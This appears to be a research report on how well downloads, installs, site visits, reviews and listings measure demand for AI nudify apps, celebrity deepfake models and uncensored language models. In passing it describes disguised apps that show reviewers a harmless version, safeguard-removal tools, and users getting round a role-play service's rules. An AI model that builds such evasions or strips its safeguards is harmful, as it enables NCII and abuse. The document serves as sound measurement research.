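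An app's ability to make fake nudes can be weak evidence that people use it for that purpose. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 could make them. Developers tend to advertise these apps as a way to make friends laugh, and most people presumably use them that way. Anyone who listed apps by capability would be treating all of those people as potential abusers.

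The October figures still show whether a 13-year-old can get hold of these tools, which is what the Tech Transparency Project set out to learn. They are also a fair measure of how much money the stores stand to lose by enforcing their rules strictly. But they are a poor measure of how many people want to undress someone. The download data don't show whether one install in 100 was for that purpose, which would be 55 million installs, or one in 1,000, which would be 5.5 million.

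ISD easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same search terms no longer brought them up. An analyst who used only those terms would have concluded that the apps were gone. Four months later, the Tech Transparency Project searched with other terms and found 135 nudify apps.

Removing an app from an app store doesn't end its use. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps Apple and Google had taken down still worked on the phones where its testers had installed them. New downloads could therefore drop to zero after a removal while the number of fake nudes people make stays the same.

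### Apps that hide what they do

Counting every install of a photo editor overstates demand for misuse, but a count can also miss that demand entirely when apps disguise their purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a November 2026 WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday services, including language tutors, workout coaches and, in one case, a tool for turning pet photos into portraits.

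According to Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics, who investigated the network, the disguised app contacts a server after installation and sends it where the user came from, the phone's language and a unique identifier. The server's reply determines whether the app shows its harmless version or its explicit one. The explicit version lets the user upload a photo of someone and insert that person into pornographic scenes.

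One apparent trigger is arriving from an ad on Facebook or Instagram. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, notes that those ads contained explicit deepfake material and that the investigators had no complete list of triggers. A researcher who opens a new account, finds such an app through the store's search box and tests it would therefore probably see a language tutor. The Tech Transparency Project uses this method, so its counts could have missed the whole network.

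Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later changed the website the apps load their content from. A clean test result may therefore be out of date within a week. Apple removed 19 of the apps.

Adding the network's downloads to the other totals would create a new error, because some people who installed the language tutor must have wanted to learn a language. Those who came from an explicit ad are much better evidence of misuse demand, but separating them requires knowing the source of each install. The operator had that information, and Meta and the app stores may hold parts of it, but outsiders have only the combined count. The figure of 400 also includes websites, so it is not a count of apps alone.

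### Visits that operators pay for

The disguised apps depended on ads to bring in the right users. Websites do this too, and their traffic data rarely show how much of it they paid for. ISD broke down the visits to its ten busiest sites by source:

| Source | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
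| Links from other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
| Paid search and email | about 12,000 | under 0.01% |

More than three-quarters of the visitors appear to have come on their own initiative, by going straight to the site or searching for it. Facebook and Instagram together accounted for about 855,000 visits, or 0.5%, compared with 90% of visits to the much smaller service that 404 Media investigated.

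But the table records only the last step before each visit. "Direct" covers people who type the address or use a bookmark, and it also tends to include visits whose origin the analytics firm can't identify, such as a tap on a link in a private message. Someone who sees an ad on Tuesday and types the address on Friday is counted as direct, the same as a regular customer.

Affiliates make the other categories hard to interpret. They earn a commission for each paying customer they send, but those customers' visits may all be counted outside "display ads". A visit from an affiliate's list of recommended tools counts as a link from another website, and one from an affiliate's video counts as social media. YouTube was the largest social source, with 1.82 million visits, and Patane found 25 channels there whose videos promised discount codes or modified versions of nudify apps.

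Affiliates also try to influence search results. Patane found advertisements for nudify services in PDF files that spammers had planted on dozens of university and government websites, which search engines tend to treat as reliable. In 54 public chats on an AI platform, someone had asked for articles that would rank well on Google, and 22 of them promoted the same nudify service. A person who searches out of curiosity about the law might land on one of these articles and click a link. The nudify site would then record a visitor from another website, with no sign that anyone had been paid.

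Display ads and paid search account for about 3% of visits, so at least that share came from paid promotion. If affiliates were behind every visit from search, links and social media, the paid share would be about 47%, or higher if ads also led to some of the direct visits. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but ISD's data can't narrow it down.

Social media mentions are even easier to fake. Puglielli and Craanen counted 410,592 mentions of their 31 tools between June 2020 and July 2025, 289,660 (71%) of them on X. In one month, about four tools received 29,126 mentions, and similar usernames and mass reposts suggested automated accounts. From late 2023 to mid-2024, the monthly total exceeded 10,000, and most of these mentions advertised a single tool. A spike on Tumblr in early 2023 came from a post that criticised such tools after a victim described her experience.

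A large number of posts doesn't guarantee an audience. Patane describes about 45,000 probably fake accounts on X that posted more than 74,000 times to promote one service in under a year. The ten most active accounts in one week drew almost no response. ISD found a single promotional post with over 33,500 likes, replies and other reactions. Counting mentions would give the fake accounts more than 74,000 times the weight of that one post. YouTube had far fewer mentions than X but sent more visitors to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study.

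Clicks on ads don't show who already wanted a nudify tool, partly because the ads are often vague. Patane found that the ads tend to avoid words like "undress" and promise "spicy" or "naughty" videos instead, next to a blurred picture of a woman. Some people who click probably expect ordinary pornography.

A crackdown on ads could help show whether they create demand or reach people who already wanted a tool. Suppose Meta removes all the ads for a service that gets 90% of its visitors from them. If the service's visits collapse and traffic to its competitors stays level, the ads were probably creating most of the interest. If visits to competitors or searches for similar tools rise by about as much as the service loses, those people already wanted a tool and have found another way to get one. Researchers would need weekly figures for a fixed list of sites and would have to check that the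 operator had not moved its ads to new domains. Indicator found more than 25,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, so it may be hard to find a period when a service's ads actually stopped.

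## Downloads of image and language models

People who run AI models on their own computers don't need a nudify site or an app, so counts of visits and installs don't include them. But they have to download the model, and the biggest hosting sites publish download counts. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models of all kinds, while Civitai specialises in image models and LoRAs.

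A download takes more effort than a search or a visit, because the person needs suitable hardware and some idea of what to do with the file, so it should be better evidence that someone means to use the model. However, many of the downloads these sites count are automated, and many people who download a model have no bad intentions.

### What Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face is a folder that can hold many files. To avoid counting one download several times, the site counts only requests for certain files, usually a small settings file. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file adds one to the total. This includes requests that fetch only information about the file, which programs send to check whether the file has changed. A program that checks for updates every morning could add 30 downloads a month to the total without downloading anything.

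Hugging Face counts downloads differently for different types of model. For GGUF, a compressed format that many people use at home, it counts every file, so someone who copies a folder with ten versions of the same model adds ten downloads. Hugging Face says that most users take only one version. For datasets, it counts everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models include no such limit.

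The counter can also miss real downloads. In *Downloads not being tracked*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone who had published several LoRAs found that the site showed downloads for only some of them. Adding a settings file helped, but the uploader suspected that the site still didn't count people who downloaded only the model weights.

Hugging Face gives two download totals for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The 30-day total falls when interest drops. The all-time total should only increase, but another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, gives daily figures for three popular language models whose all-time totals fell by between 3.6% and 10.4% over five days in June 2026. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. Estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next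 would have given about minus 376,000 for one of these models on one day.

### How many downloads come from people

Software generates a large share of the requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program for running language models whose automatic tests keep downloading an old, small model that hardly anyone uses. Hugging Face's own services have also added to the totals. When jodiak asked in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?* why an unused private model had 11 downloads, an employee explained that the site's hosted demo raised the counter. Hugging Face reports that coding agents, a newer source, have sent it tens of millions of requests. According to AI World, some uploaders also download their own models repeatedly to make them look popular.

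Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to count each user at most once a day for each model. They arrived at 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The public counters totalled 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, about 20 times as many, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). The dates differ slightly, and Longpre and colleagues left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, but those account for only 2.4% of downloads. Most of the gap probably comes from repeated requests.

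Dividing every model's count by 20 would not fix this, because automated systems inflate the totals of small models in particular (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Longpre and colleagues deal with old models by counting only downloads within a year of a model's release. That is a sensible way to measure current popularity, but a poor way to measure misuse demand if people keep using an old uncensored model because it still does what they want.

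Download counts also leave out a lot of use. A company that downloads a model once can serve thousands of customers with it, and many people get their copy from another site. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one of five other platforms.

| Count | What adds one | Repeats removed | Period |
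|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, models | A request for certain files | No | Last 30 days or all time |
| Hugging Face, datasets | All files one address fetches from a dataset | Within five minutes | Not compared here |
| Longpre and colleagues | One user fetching a model | Within a day | June 2020 to August 2025 |
| Civitai, as Hawkins and colleagues used it | A download of a model | Unknown | Lifetime of the model |

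Lambert and Brand argue that download counts are still useful because they show the same trends as other usage data. This seems right for broad trends. Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025 both in downloads and on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for its customers. But the two measures can diverge for a particular family of models. Meta's Llama gained about 150 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, while its share of the text processed by OpenRouter's top ten open models had fallen from 37% in January 2025 to zero in January 2026.

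Hugging Face warns in its guide for researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine rankings and absolute comparisons. Estimates of misuse demand usually need an absolute number for a small group of models, which is the kind of figure for which these counts are least reliable.

### Celebrity models on Civitai

The best-known download figure for deepfake models comes from Hawkins and colleagues. They used Civitai's API to collect every model that uploaders tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024. They checked the tag and found that almost all of these models were for making photorealistic images of identifiable people, usually named in the model's title.

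| Models tagged "Celebrity" | Count |
|---|---|
| Models | 34,439 |
| Downloads | 14,908,183 |
| LoRAs | 27,549 (80%) |
| Also tagged "sexy" | 4,998 (14.5%) |
| Also tagged "nude" | 77 (0.2%) |
| Uploaders | 2,804 |
| Uploaders with only one such model | 1,397 |
| Models from the busiest uploader | 975 |

Half of the uploaders posted a single model each, together accounting for only 4% of the total. The other half averaged about 23 each. The count therefore mostly reflects a small group of enthusiasts, one of whom posted almost 3% of the models.

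Downloads were spread across many models. The 100 most downloaded had about 1.43 million downloads between them, less than 10% of the total, and the other 34,339 averaged about 390 each. Many users were evidently looking for a particular person who was not among the biggest stars. Over 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked up the subjects of the 100 most downloaded models and found 97 women, one man and two mixed groups.

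It is hard to say how many of the 14.9 million downloads reflect misuse demand. Some people presumably wanted fan art or a parody film poster. The "sexy" tag can't separate them from people who wanted NCII, because uploaders had a reason to leave it out. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but did not ban models that could make them, so an uploader could keep a model online by advertising it with innocent pictures. The share of models with openly sexual tags therefore likely underestimates precision. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models produced.

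The number of people who downloaded these models is just as uncertain. The 14.9 million downloads would represent about 1.5 million people if each user downloaded ten celebrity models, or about 150,000 if the typical user was a collector who downloaded 100. Civitai's interface shows one lifetime download total for each model, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer.

### The hand-labelled sample and the rise of Flux

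Tags depend on the uploader's honesty, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a smaller sample by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with the name of one of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion or Flux, in the title. Stable Diffusion's open models date from 2022, and Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. After removing rarely used models and plain copies, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349.

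| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Civitai | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake models on Civitai | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Lifetime downloads of these deepfake models | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Models on Hugging Face | 3,872 | 1,286 |
| Deepfake models on Hugging Face | 11 (0.3%) | 186 (14.5%) |

About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women, and on Civitai those models received 98% of the downloads. This gender split is the study's best-supported result because it appears in the tags, the top 100 and the hand-labelled sample, and repeat downloads and missing models seem unlikely to reverse it.

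The evidence that Flux increased demand is weaker. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfakes. But LoRAs made for Stable Diffusion don't work with Flux, so some of the jump may have come from uploaders remaking their old celebrity models for the newer and better generator.

Flux deepfake models gathered nearly as many downloads in five months as Stable Diffusion ones had in over two years, but this comparison includes only models with the generator's name in the title. The hand-labelled sample contains 1,884 deepfake models from Civitai, while the "Celebrity" tag turned up 34,439. Uploaders may have put "Flux" in the title more often than "Stable Diffusion" because users needed to know the model was for the new generator.

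The celebrity models averaged about 570,000 downloads a month over the 26 months. The Flux deepfakes in the sample averaged about 144,000 a month from August to December 2024. Those downloads could have added to the earlier demand or replaced part of it. Monthly snapshots of each model's total would have shown which happened, but a lifetime total doesn't show when people downloaded the model.

Comparing the two sites is also risky. Stable Diffusion models with openly sexual names had 412,207 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, more than the 305,355 that similar models had received over their lifetime on Civitai. Hugging Face may have been much more important for such models, or automatic requests may have inflated its total. Hawkins and colleagues could not check whether this had happened.

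In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, so the site can no longer be used to measure demand for them. A researcher who repeated the search after the ban would find far fewer celebrity models, but the drop would reflect the new rule rather than lower demand. As with deleted apps, people could keep using the models they already had, and uploaders could post their files elsewhere. Hugging Face had 197 deepfake models in December 2024, which provides a baseline for checking whether uploaders moved there. If that number rose sharply soon after the ban, they probably did.

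### Uncensored language models

Language models pose a harder problem because their names rarely show what people will use them for. A name can even suggest the opposite of a model's purpose. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* shows that the seventh most downloaded model on the site in October 2025 had "nsfw" (not safe for work) in its name. That model detects explicit images, so websites can use it to block them. An analyst who measured demand for pornography by adding up the downloads of every model with "nsfw" in its name would have included this filter.

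Lin and colleagues wanted a more reliable method than keywords, so they relied on the fact that most models descend from other models and uploaders often say which ones. Testing every model was impractical because Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all would keep a single machine busy for 13 years.

They started with 17,104 candidates, most of them found by searching for terms that uploaders use for uncensored models. They then built a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each arrow shows which one came from which. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as having safeguards, based on the developers' descriptions. A neural network learned from these examples to classify the rest by their descriptions and their neighbours in the graph. For example, it would probably classify a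 model with a vague description as uncensored if the model came from an uncensored parent and a dataset full of harmful material.

This method produced the list of 11,598 models. On the labelled models, its precision and recall were both close to 99%, compared with 83% and 74% for keyword matching. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because models whose makers describe them clearly are the easiest to classify. But Lin and colleagues also asked each of 84 models from the list 55 harmful questions, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the questions without a standard refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

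Even a perfect list of uncensored models, though, would not show why anyone downloaded them.

### The case of Mistral-7B-v0.1

The most downloaded model on the list was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 19,975,745 downloads. The French company Mistral AI released it in September 2023 as a base model, which continues a text and which other developers adapt. It fits the usual definition of an uncensored model because it had no safeguards. But there were never any safeguards to remove, and the model was among the most popular starting points for ordinary work. Lambert and Brand attribute Europe's early lead in open-model downloads entirely to this model and a larger one from the same company.

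Treating this model's 20 million downloads as misuse demand would therefore be a serious mistake. If repeat downloads inflated its total by a factor of 20, as they did for the whole site, counting each user once a day would leave about a million. The number of harmful downloads would then be 1,000 if one in 1,000 had a harmful purpose and 100,000 if one in ten did, and the published count is equally consistent with both.

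There are other cases like Mistral-7B-v0.1. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million (47%), and most of the ten are general-purpose models. Three are early research models from a single family, with 24 million downloads combined. The smallest of the three is too weak for most practical purposes, so a good part of its 5.7 million downloads probably came from automated tests.

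General-purpose models are also misused to some extent. Sellers have reportedly built criminal chatbots on another research model in the top ten. But a seller needs to download the model only once to serve all their customers, so download counts can exaggerate harmless use and miss most of the harmful use.

Analysts could learn more from download counts by comparing an uncensored model with the ordinary version it came from. If downloads of the uncensored version rise from 2% to 4% of the ordinary version's, site-wide growth can't explain the change. Automatic requests could still distort the percentage, since the ordinary version probably attracts more of them, but the trend in the percentage would be more informative than the raw count.

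### Originals and copies

Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of the 11,598 models, about three-quarters, were compressed copies of other models. In a later study covering January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs counted originals and copies separately. It searched Hugging Face by keyword, collected everything from 15 known producers, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 results. This left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

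The originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average was 1.9.

The number of copies is an unreliable sign of popularity because three accounts made 52% of them. The largest of these accounts takes requests, so its copies partly reflect what people want. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of which are uncensored. Because the student converts almost everything, the copies from that account show little about demand.

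Copies split one model's downloads across several accounts, so an analyst who counted only the original would miss everyone who downloaded a compressed version. Deleted accounts also leave gaps. One of the three big repackagers, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, so a repeat of the count would miss those models and their downloads.

### Applications on GitHub

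An application built on a model is evidence that someone did more than download it. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, and found 1,643 projects that use or recommend an uncensored language model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The researchers classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

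Lin and colleagues found 229 such applications on GitHub and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all of which offered erotic role-play or stories. The later study, by 10a Labs, found almost the same share of erotic applications (92 of 1,643). The main difference is that 10a Labs also found hundreds of security tools, including nine malware generators, while Lin and colleagues found no hacking applications on GitHub. The difference could reflect a real change, the later study's wider search or a different definition of malicious.

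The 25% figure also has an unmeasured margin of error. 10a Labs had a language model classify each project once, with no human checks, whereas two people reviewed each project for Lin and colleagues. If the model caught every malicious project but wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, the true share would be about 17%.

GitHub shows interest in a project through its counts of stars, which are bookmarks, and forks, which are personal copies of the code. Each account can star a project only once, so star counts avoid the repeat counting that affects downloads. But people star projects that they mean to read about and never run, and those who use a hacking tool may prefer not to star it publicly.

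The 1,643 projects had over 11,600 stars and 1,800 forks in total, an average of about seven stars and one fork each. One group of 109 projects, all built on models from the same producer, had 37% of the stars. A tool for malicious hacking had 201 stars, and a malware generator by the same author had 25. These numbers are small compared with the millions of downloads. Most of these projects seem to have a tiny audience, although one capable criminal with a copy of the code could still do a lot of damage.

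### Does use follow ease of deployment?

10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easy the models are to install than on how many models there are. One reason is that the number of applications started growing rapidly months before uploads surged, so the surge can't have caused that growth. The surge followed the release of a tool that automates the removal of safeguards. Monthly output of original uncensored models then rose from about 89 to about 338.

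10a Labs links the growth to a registry that installs a model with a single command. The registry is mentioned in the instructions of 43% of the projects, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing doesn't establish that easier installation caused the growth. Developers of ordinary AI applications may well use the same registry just as often, and without that comparison, the 43% figure is weak evidence of why people chose an uncensored model.

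The most popular family of uncensored models is also ambiguous evidence. It powers 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in the registry. However, its creator had also published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, so the family was both easy to install and plentiful. The producer with 1,800 copies is a better test. Its models appear in only 109 applications, which supports the view that a large supply is not enough for wide use.

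General growth in open models could explain much of the rise. The number of new uncensored applications grew about five- or sixfold between mid-2024 and late 2025. Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of mainstream open language models grew sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026. The periods and measures differ, but the figures don't show that interest in uncensored models grew faster than interest in open models in general. Coding assistants also made it much easier to write any kind of application during this time.

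A fair test would also track applications that use ordinary models from the same registry. If those applications grew at the same rate as the ones using uncensored models, the growth in uncensored applications was probably part of the wider trend. If uncensored applications grew faster after the uncensored models became easy to install, 10a Labs' conclusion would be much stronger. The data would also have to run well into 2026, because applications built in response to the surge in uploads might take months to appear.

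If 10a Labs is right, the rise in applications may not mean that more people wanted uncensored models, because many who would have liked one in 2024 may not have known how to install it.

### Legitimate reasons for wanting an uncensored model

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who download uncensored models, so the best evidence about their reasons is what the developers advertise. Lin and colleagues sorted the models into categories by keywords in their tags and descriptions, and a model could belong to more than one.

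| Advertised function | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Explicit role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Explicit stories | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
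| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues call all of these "malicious functionalities", which is too broad. Sexual stories about invented adults are legal in many countries, and a crime novelist may need a violent scene that an ordinary model won't write. Fiction is probably the most common reason people want an uncensored model, given how many are advertised for it. But not everything in the category is harmless. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service where users had created prompts involving child sexual abuse. After the service began removing these prompts, some users kept finding ways around the rules.

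Security work is more evenly balanced between legitimate and criminal uses. Companies hire testers to break into their own systems, and these testers need the same answers as criminals. Some firms openly publish models for this purpose. So we can't tell from the number of security models how many of their users are attackers. Security models are also only 4% of the list, so a large total for uncensored models doesn't imply a large total for cybercrime.

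Researchers also add to the download counts. Lin and colleagues had to run 106 models to check their own classifier, and people who build safety filters may want harmful text to test them on. Their downloads are probably few compared with those of hobbyists, but a handful of research groups could noticeably raise the count for an obscure model with 200 downloads.

Finally, some people with harmful purposes don't need an uncensored model. In Lin and colleagues' test, the models with safeguards still answered 23% of the harmful questions, although their answers were less harmful on average. Anyone who got what they wanted from one of these models would be counted only in the downloads of an ordinary model, among millions of people who wanted help with homework or code.

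## Marketplace listings and sales

Payments are better evidence of how strongly people want a tool than free downloads are. But marketplaces rarely publish their sales, so researchers estimate them from public listings, prices, reviews and, on some sites, requests from buyers.

### Estimating sales from reviews

The usual method treats each review as one order:

estimated revenue = number of reviews × listed price

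Many customers never leave a review, so the number of reviews is normally a lower bound on the number of orders. In 2017, Dutch police seized the database of Hansa, an illegal online market, which made it possible to test how low that bound is. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, compared the database with copies of Hansa's public pages that they had saved while the market was running. Hansa's revenue was about $50 million, and the estimate from the public pages was about a quarter of that.

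Part of the gap came from buyers who left no review, and part from pages the researchers never captured. They had 14 usable copies of the site from almost two years, and still missed about 46% of the listings, reviews and other items. In their simulations, one copy captured 14% of a market on average, and two captured 30%. Most studies of AI services described below rely on a single copy.

The share of buyers who leave reviews differs between sites, so it would be wrong to multiply every such estimate by four. Reviews are more reliable for comparing sellers. Stinenbosch (2019) also tested these methods on a seized market's database and found that they explained much of the variation in sales and could identify the leading sellers.

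| Problem | Effect on the sales estimate |
|---|---|
| The buyer leaves no review | Too low |
| Buyer and seller make the deal privately | Too low |
| The listing disappears before researchers save it | Too low |
| The seller posts fake reviews | Too high |
| The seller raises the price after most of the sales | Revenue too high |
| The seller takes the money and delivers nothing | Sales correct, but use of the tool too high |

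Fake reviews can turn a lower bound on sales based on review counts into an overestimate. Suppose a seller has 20 real customers, ten of whom leave reviews, and adds 30 fake reviews. A researcher who counted each review as an order would get 40, twice the true number.

### AI sexual content on Fiverr

Fiverr is a large marketplace where freelancers sell services such as logo design at fixed prices. Its rules forbid sexual content and deepfakes. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman report searching Fiverr for both in November 2025. They found 810 candidate listings through 21 search phrases, Fiverr's public site index and links between related listings. A language model classified 593 of them as offering AI sexual content, based on their text. For comparison, they also collected 1,028 listings from three ordinary AI categories and from logo design.

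One of the researchers then checked 200 listings by hand. Every listing the model had labelled as sexual was correct, a precision of 100%. Its reported recall was lower, at 71.4%, mainly because the model read only text and some sellers showed the sexual content only in pictures. The recall figure is doubtful because the researchers also describe 57 missed listings, which with 100 correct labels would mean a recall of 64%. Either way, 593 is probably an undercount of the sexual listings among the candidates.

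| | AI sexual content | AI artists | AI avatars | AI image editing | Logo design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listings | 593 | 266 | 249 | 228 | 285 |
| Mean revenue | $575 | $452 | $387 | $312 | $593 |
| Median revenue | $60 | $120 | $80 | $65 | $185 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The revenue figures are lifetime estimates for sellers with at least one sale. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all sellers earn the same to 1 if one seller earns everything. Among sellers of AI sexual content, the top 10% earned 60.7% of the estimated revenue.

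Dawoud and colleagues estimated a listing's revenue by adding its number of reviews to its number of orders in progress, then multiplying the total by the price of its cheapest package. This estimate can be far too low because some sellers charged up to $600 for their top package. If a customer buys a $600 package from a seller whose cheapest one costs $15, the formula counts only $15.

The totals are still small. Only 44.5% of the sexual listings, or about 264, had ever made a sale. If each belonged to a different seller, their combined revenue would be about $150,000. Even four times that amount would be less than 2% of the $36 million a year that Indicator estimated nudify websites may earn. People who want a fake nude apparently have little need to hire a freelancer, because a website can make one in seconds.

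The estimated total also depends heavily on the top seller, whose estimated $33,660 is more than a fifth of it. If that seller had recently raised prices, or had collected the reviews for another service before rewriting the listing, the total would be noticeably too high.

### Lawful adult content and deepfakes

On Fiverr, 82.8% of the sexual listings (about 491) had features that could be used to make deepfakes, compared with around 1% in the ordinary AI categories. Having these features doesn't show that a seller made NCII or that customers wanted it.

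The researchers told the language model to flag a listing as deepfake-related if it offered face swaps, work from reference photos or "identity manipulation". About 123 listings (20.7%) offered to train a custom model, and about eight (1.4%) explicitly asked for photos of a real person. Together, these groups contain at most about 130 listings. At least 361 of the flagged listings therefore had neither feature, so their flags must be based on face swaps or on the model's reading of the text. The manual check tested whether listings were sexual and did not verify the deepfake flag.

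The count of eight may be much too low. In the image-editing category, the model found no listings that required customers' photos, though sellers could hardly do their work without them. It seems to have missed requirements that were too obvious for sellers to state.

Many customers probably wanted pictures of a fictional person. More than half of the sexual listings (54.2%) mentioned OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content to subscribers, and many sellers offered to create an "AI influencer" for it. Deceiving subscribers about whether the influencer is real may be fraud, but it isn't NCII. Adult performers may also want AI pictures of themselves, and making these with their consent is lawful in many places.

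The same listing can serve all of these customers as well as an abuser. One seller offered realistic images of a person for $15, with an optional reference photo and a choice of sexual or non-sexual versions. That photo could come from a performer who wants images of herself or from a man who wants images of his ex-girlfriend. Only the order and the messages would show the difference, and the researchers don't have those records, which Fiverr holds.

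### Did most of the sellers really arrive in 2025?

Dawoud and colleagues found that 74.9% of sellers of AI sexual content on Fiverr had joined in 2025, compared with 28.0% of sellers in the ordinary categories. They conclude that this segment is growing fast. But they collected data only once, so their count excludes sellers Fiverr had already removed.

Removals alone could produce the same figure without any growth. Suppose 100 such sellers join every year, and Fiverr removes three-quarters of the earlier ones each year:

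| Year of joining | Sellers who joined | Still there at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 100 | 25 |
| 2023 | 100 | 6 |
| 2022 | 100 | 2 |

Of the 133 who remain, 100 (75%) joined in 2025. The comparison with ordinary categories doesn't rule this out, because Fiverr has no reason to remove logo designers. Sellers who return with new accounts after a ban would raise the percentage further.

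Some evidence does suggest real growth, though. Hundreds of openly sexual listings were online despite the rules, so Fiverr may have been removing sellers much more slowly than that. The number of new sellers also rose sharply in July and August and again in November, whereas steady removals would produce a smooth rise towards the present. And some sellers had offered different services before, so they counted as old members even if they had only just started selling sexual content.

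Some growth therefore seems likely, but the 74.9% figure doesn't measure it. Monthly snapshots would show how many sellers arrived and how many disappeared. A drop in a later count would be hard to interpret, because the researchers gave Fiverr a list of offending listings before they published, and the drop might only show that Fiverr had acted on it. The number of new sellers also measures supply rather than demand, and more than half of the listings had no customers yet.

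### Watching and commissioning on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes had both a large audience and a marketplace for custom videos, so researchers can use it to compare demand for watching sexual deepfakes with demand for making them. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023.

| MrDeepFakes in late 2023 | Count |
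|---|---|
| Videos | 42,986 |
| People depicted | about 3,800 |
| Views | over 1.5 billion |
| Users who had uploaded a video | 1,880 |
| Paid requests for a video | 830 |
| Buyers who posted them | 707 |

There were about 1.8 million views for every paid request. Each view is one play of a video, so one person can account for many views. If viewers watched 100 videos each on average, there were 15 million of them, and if they watched 1,000, there were 1.5 million.

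Watching these videos can add to the harm, and the audience gives creators a reason to make more. But viewers don't need to use AI or ask anyone else to use it, so views don't measure misuse demand as defined here. Using the 1.5 billion views to estimate how many people want to make deepfakes would give a number that is far too high.

The 707 buyers are much better evidence, because they wanted a video that didn't exist and said they would pay for it. But they are only part of the demand for making deepfakes. Others posted unpaid requests. The section on creation tools held 57% of the forum's threads, which suggests that many members preferred to make their own.

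More than 90% of the buyers posted only one public request. Some may not have wanted another video, while others may have found a seller they liked and ordered privately after that. About a quarter of the video descriptions included contact details or invited private messages, so those videos could also serve as advertisements.

Han and colleagues found prices in only 58 posts. Sellers asked for $87.50 on average, but prices ranged from $1 to $1,500, depending partly on how difficult the scene was and how many pictures of the target were available. If each of the 830 requests had led to one sale at the average price, buyers would have spent about $73,000.

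That figure could be too high or too low. Nearly 95% of paid requests got a reply, but a reply does not necessarily mean a sale, and a single seller had answered 531 requests. Private orders could have been worth far more than the public ones. The researchers also found 292 Bitcoin addresses that creators had posted for donations. A fifth of them had received at least $1,000, but nobody could tell which payments were for deepfakes.

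Some custom orders targeted people the buyers knew. The site said it allowed only celebrities, but in eight of 263 sampled paid requests, the buyer said the target was not a celebrity. One buyer wanted a video of a girl he liked, and another asked for one of his partner. The second buyer reported that he sent just a few photos and got the video within a week. He may have had his partner's consent, but the site had no reliable way to check.

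According to Dawoud and colleagues, MrDeepFakes shut down permanently in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support. Days earlier, the US Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to share NCII, including deepfakes. The closure ended the data series, but demand may have continued, since buyers and sellers could go elsewhere.

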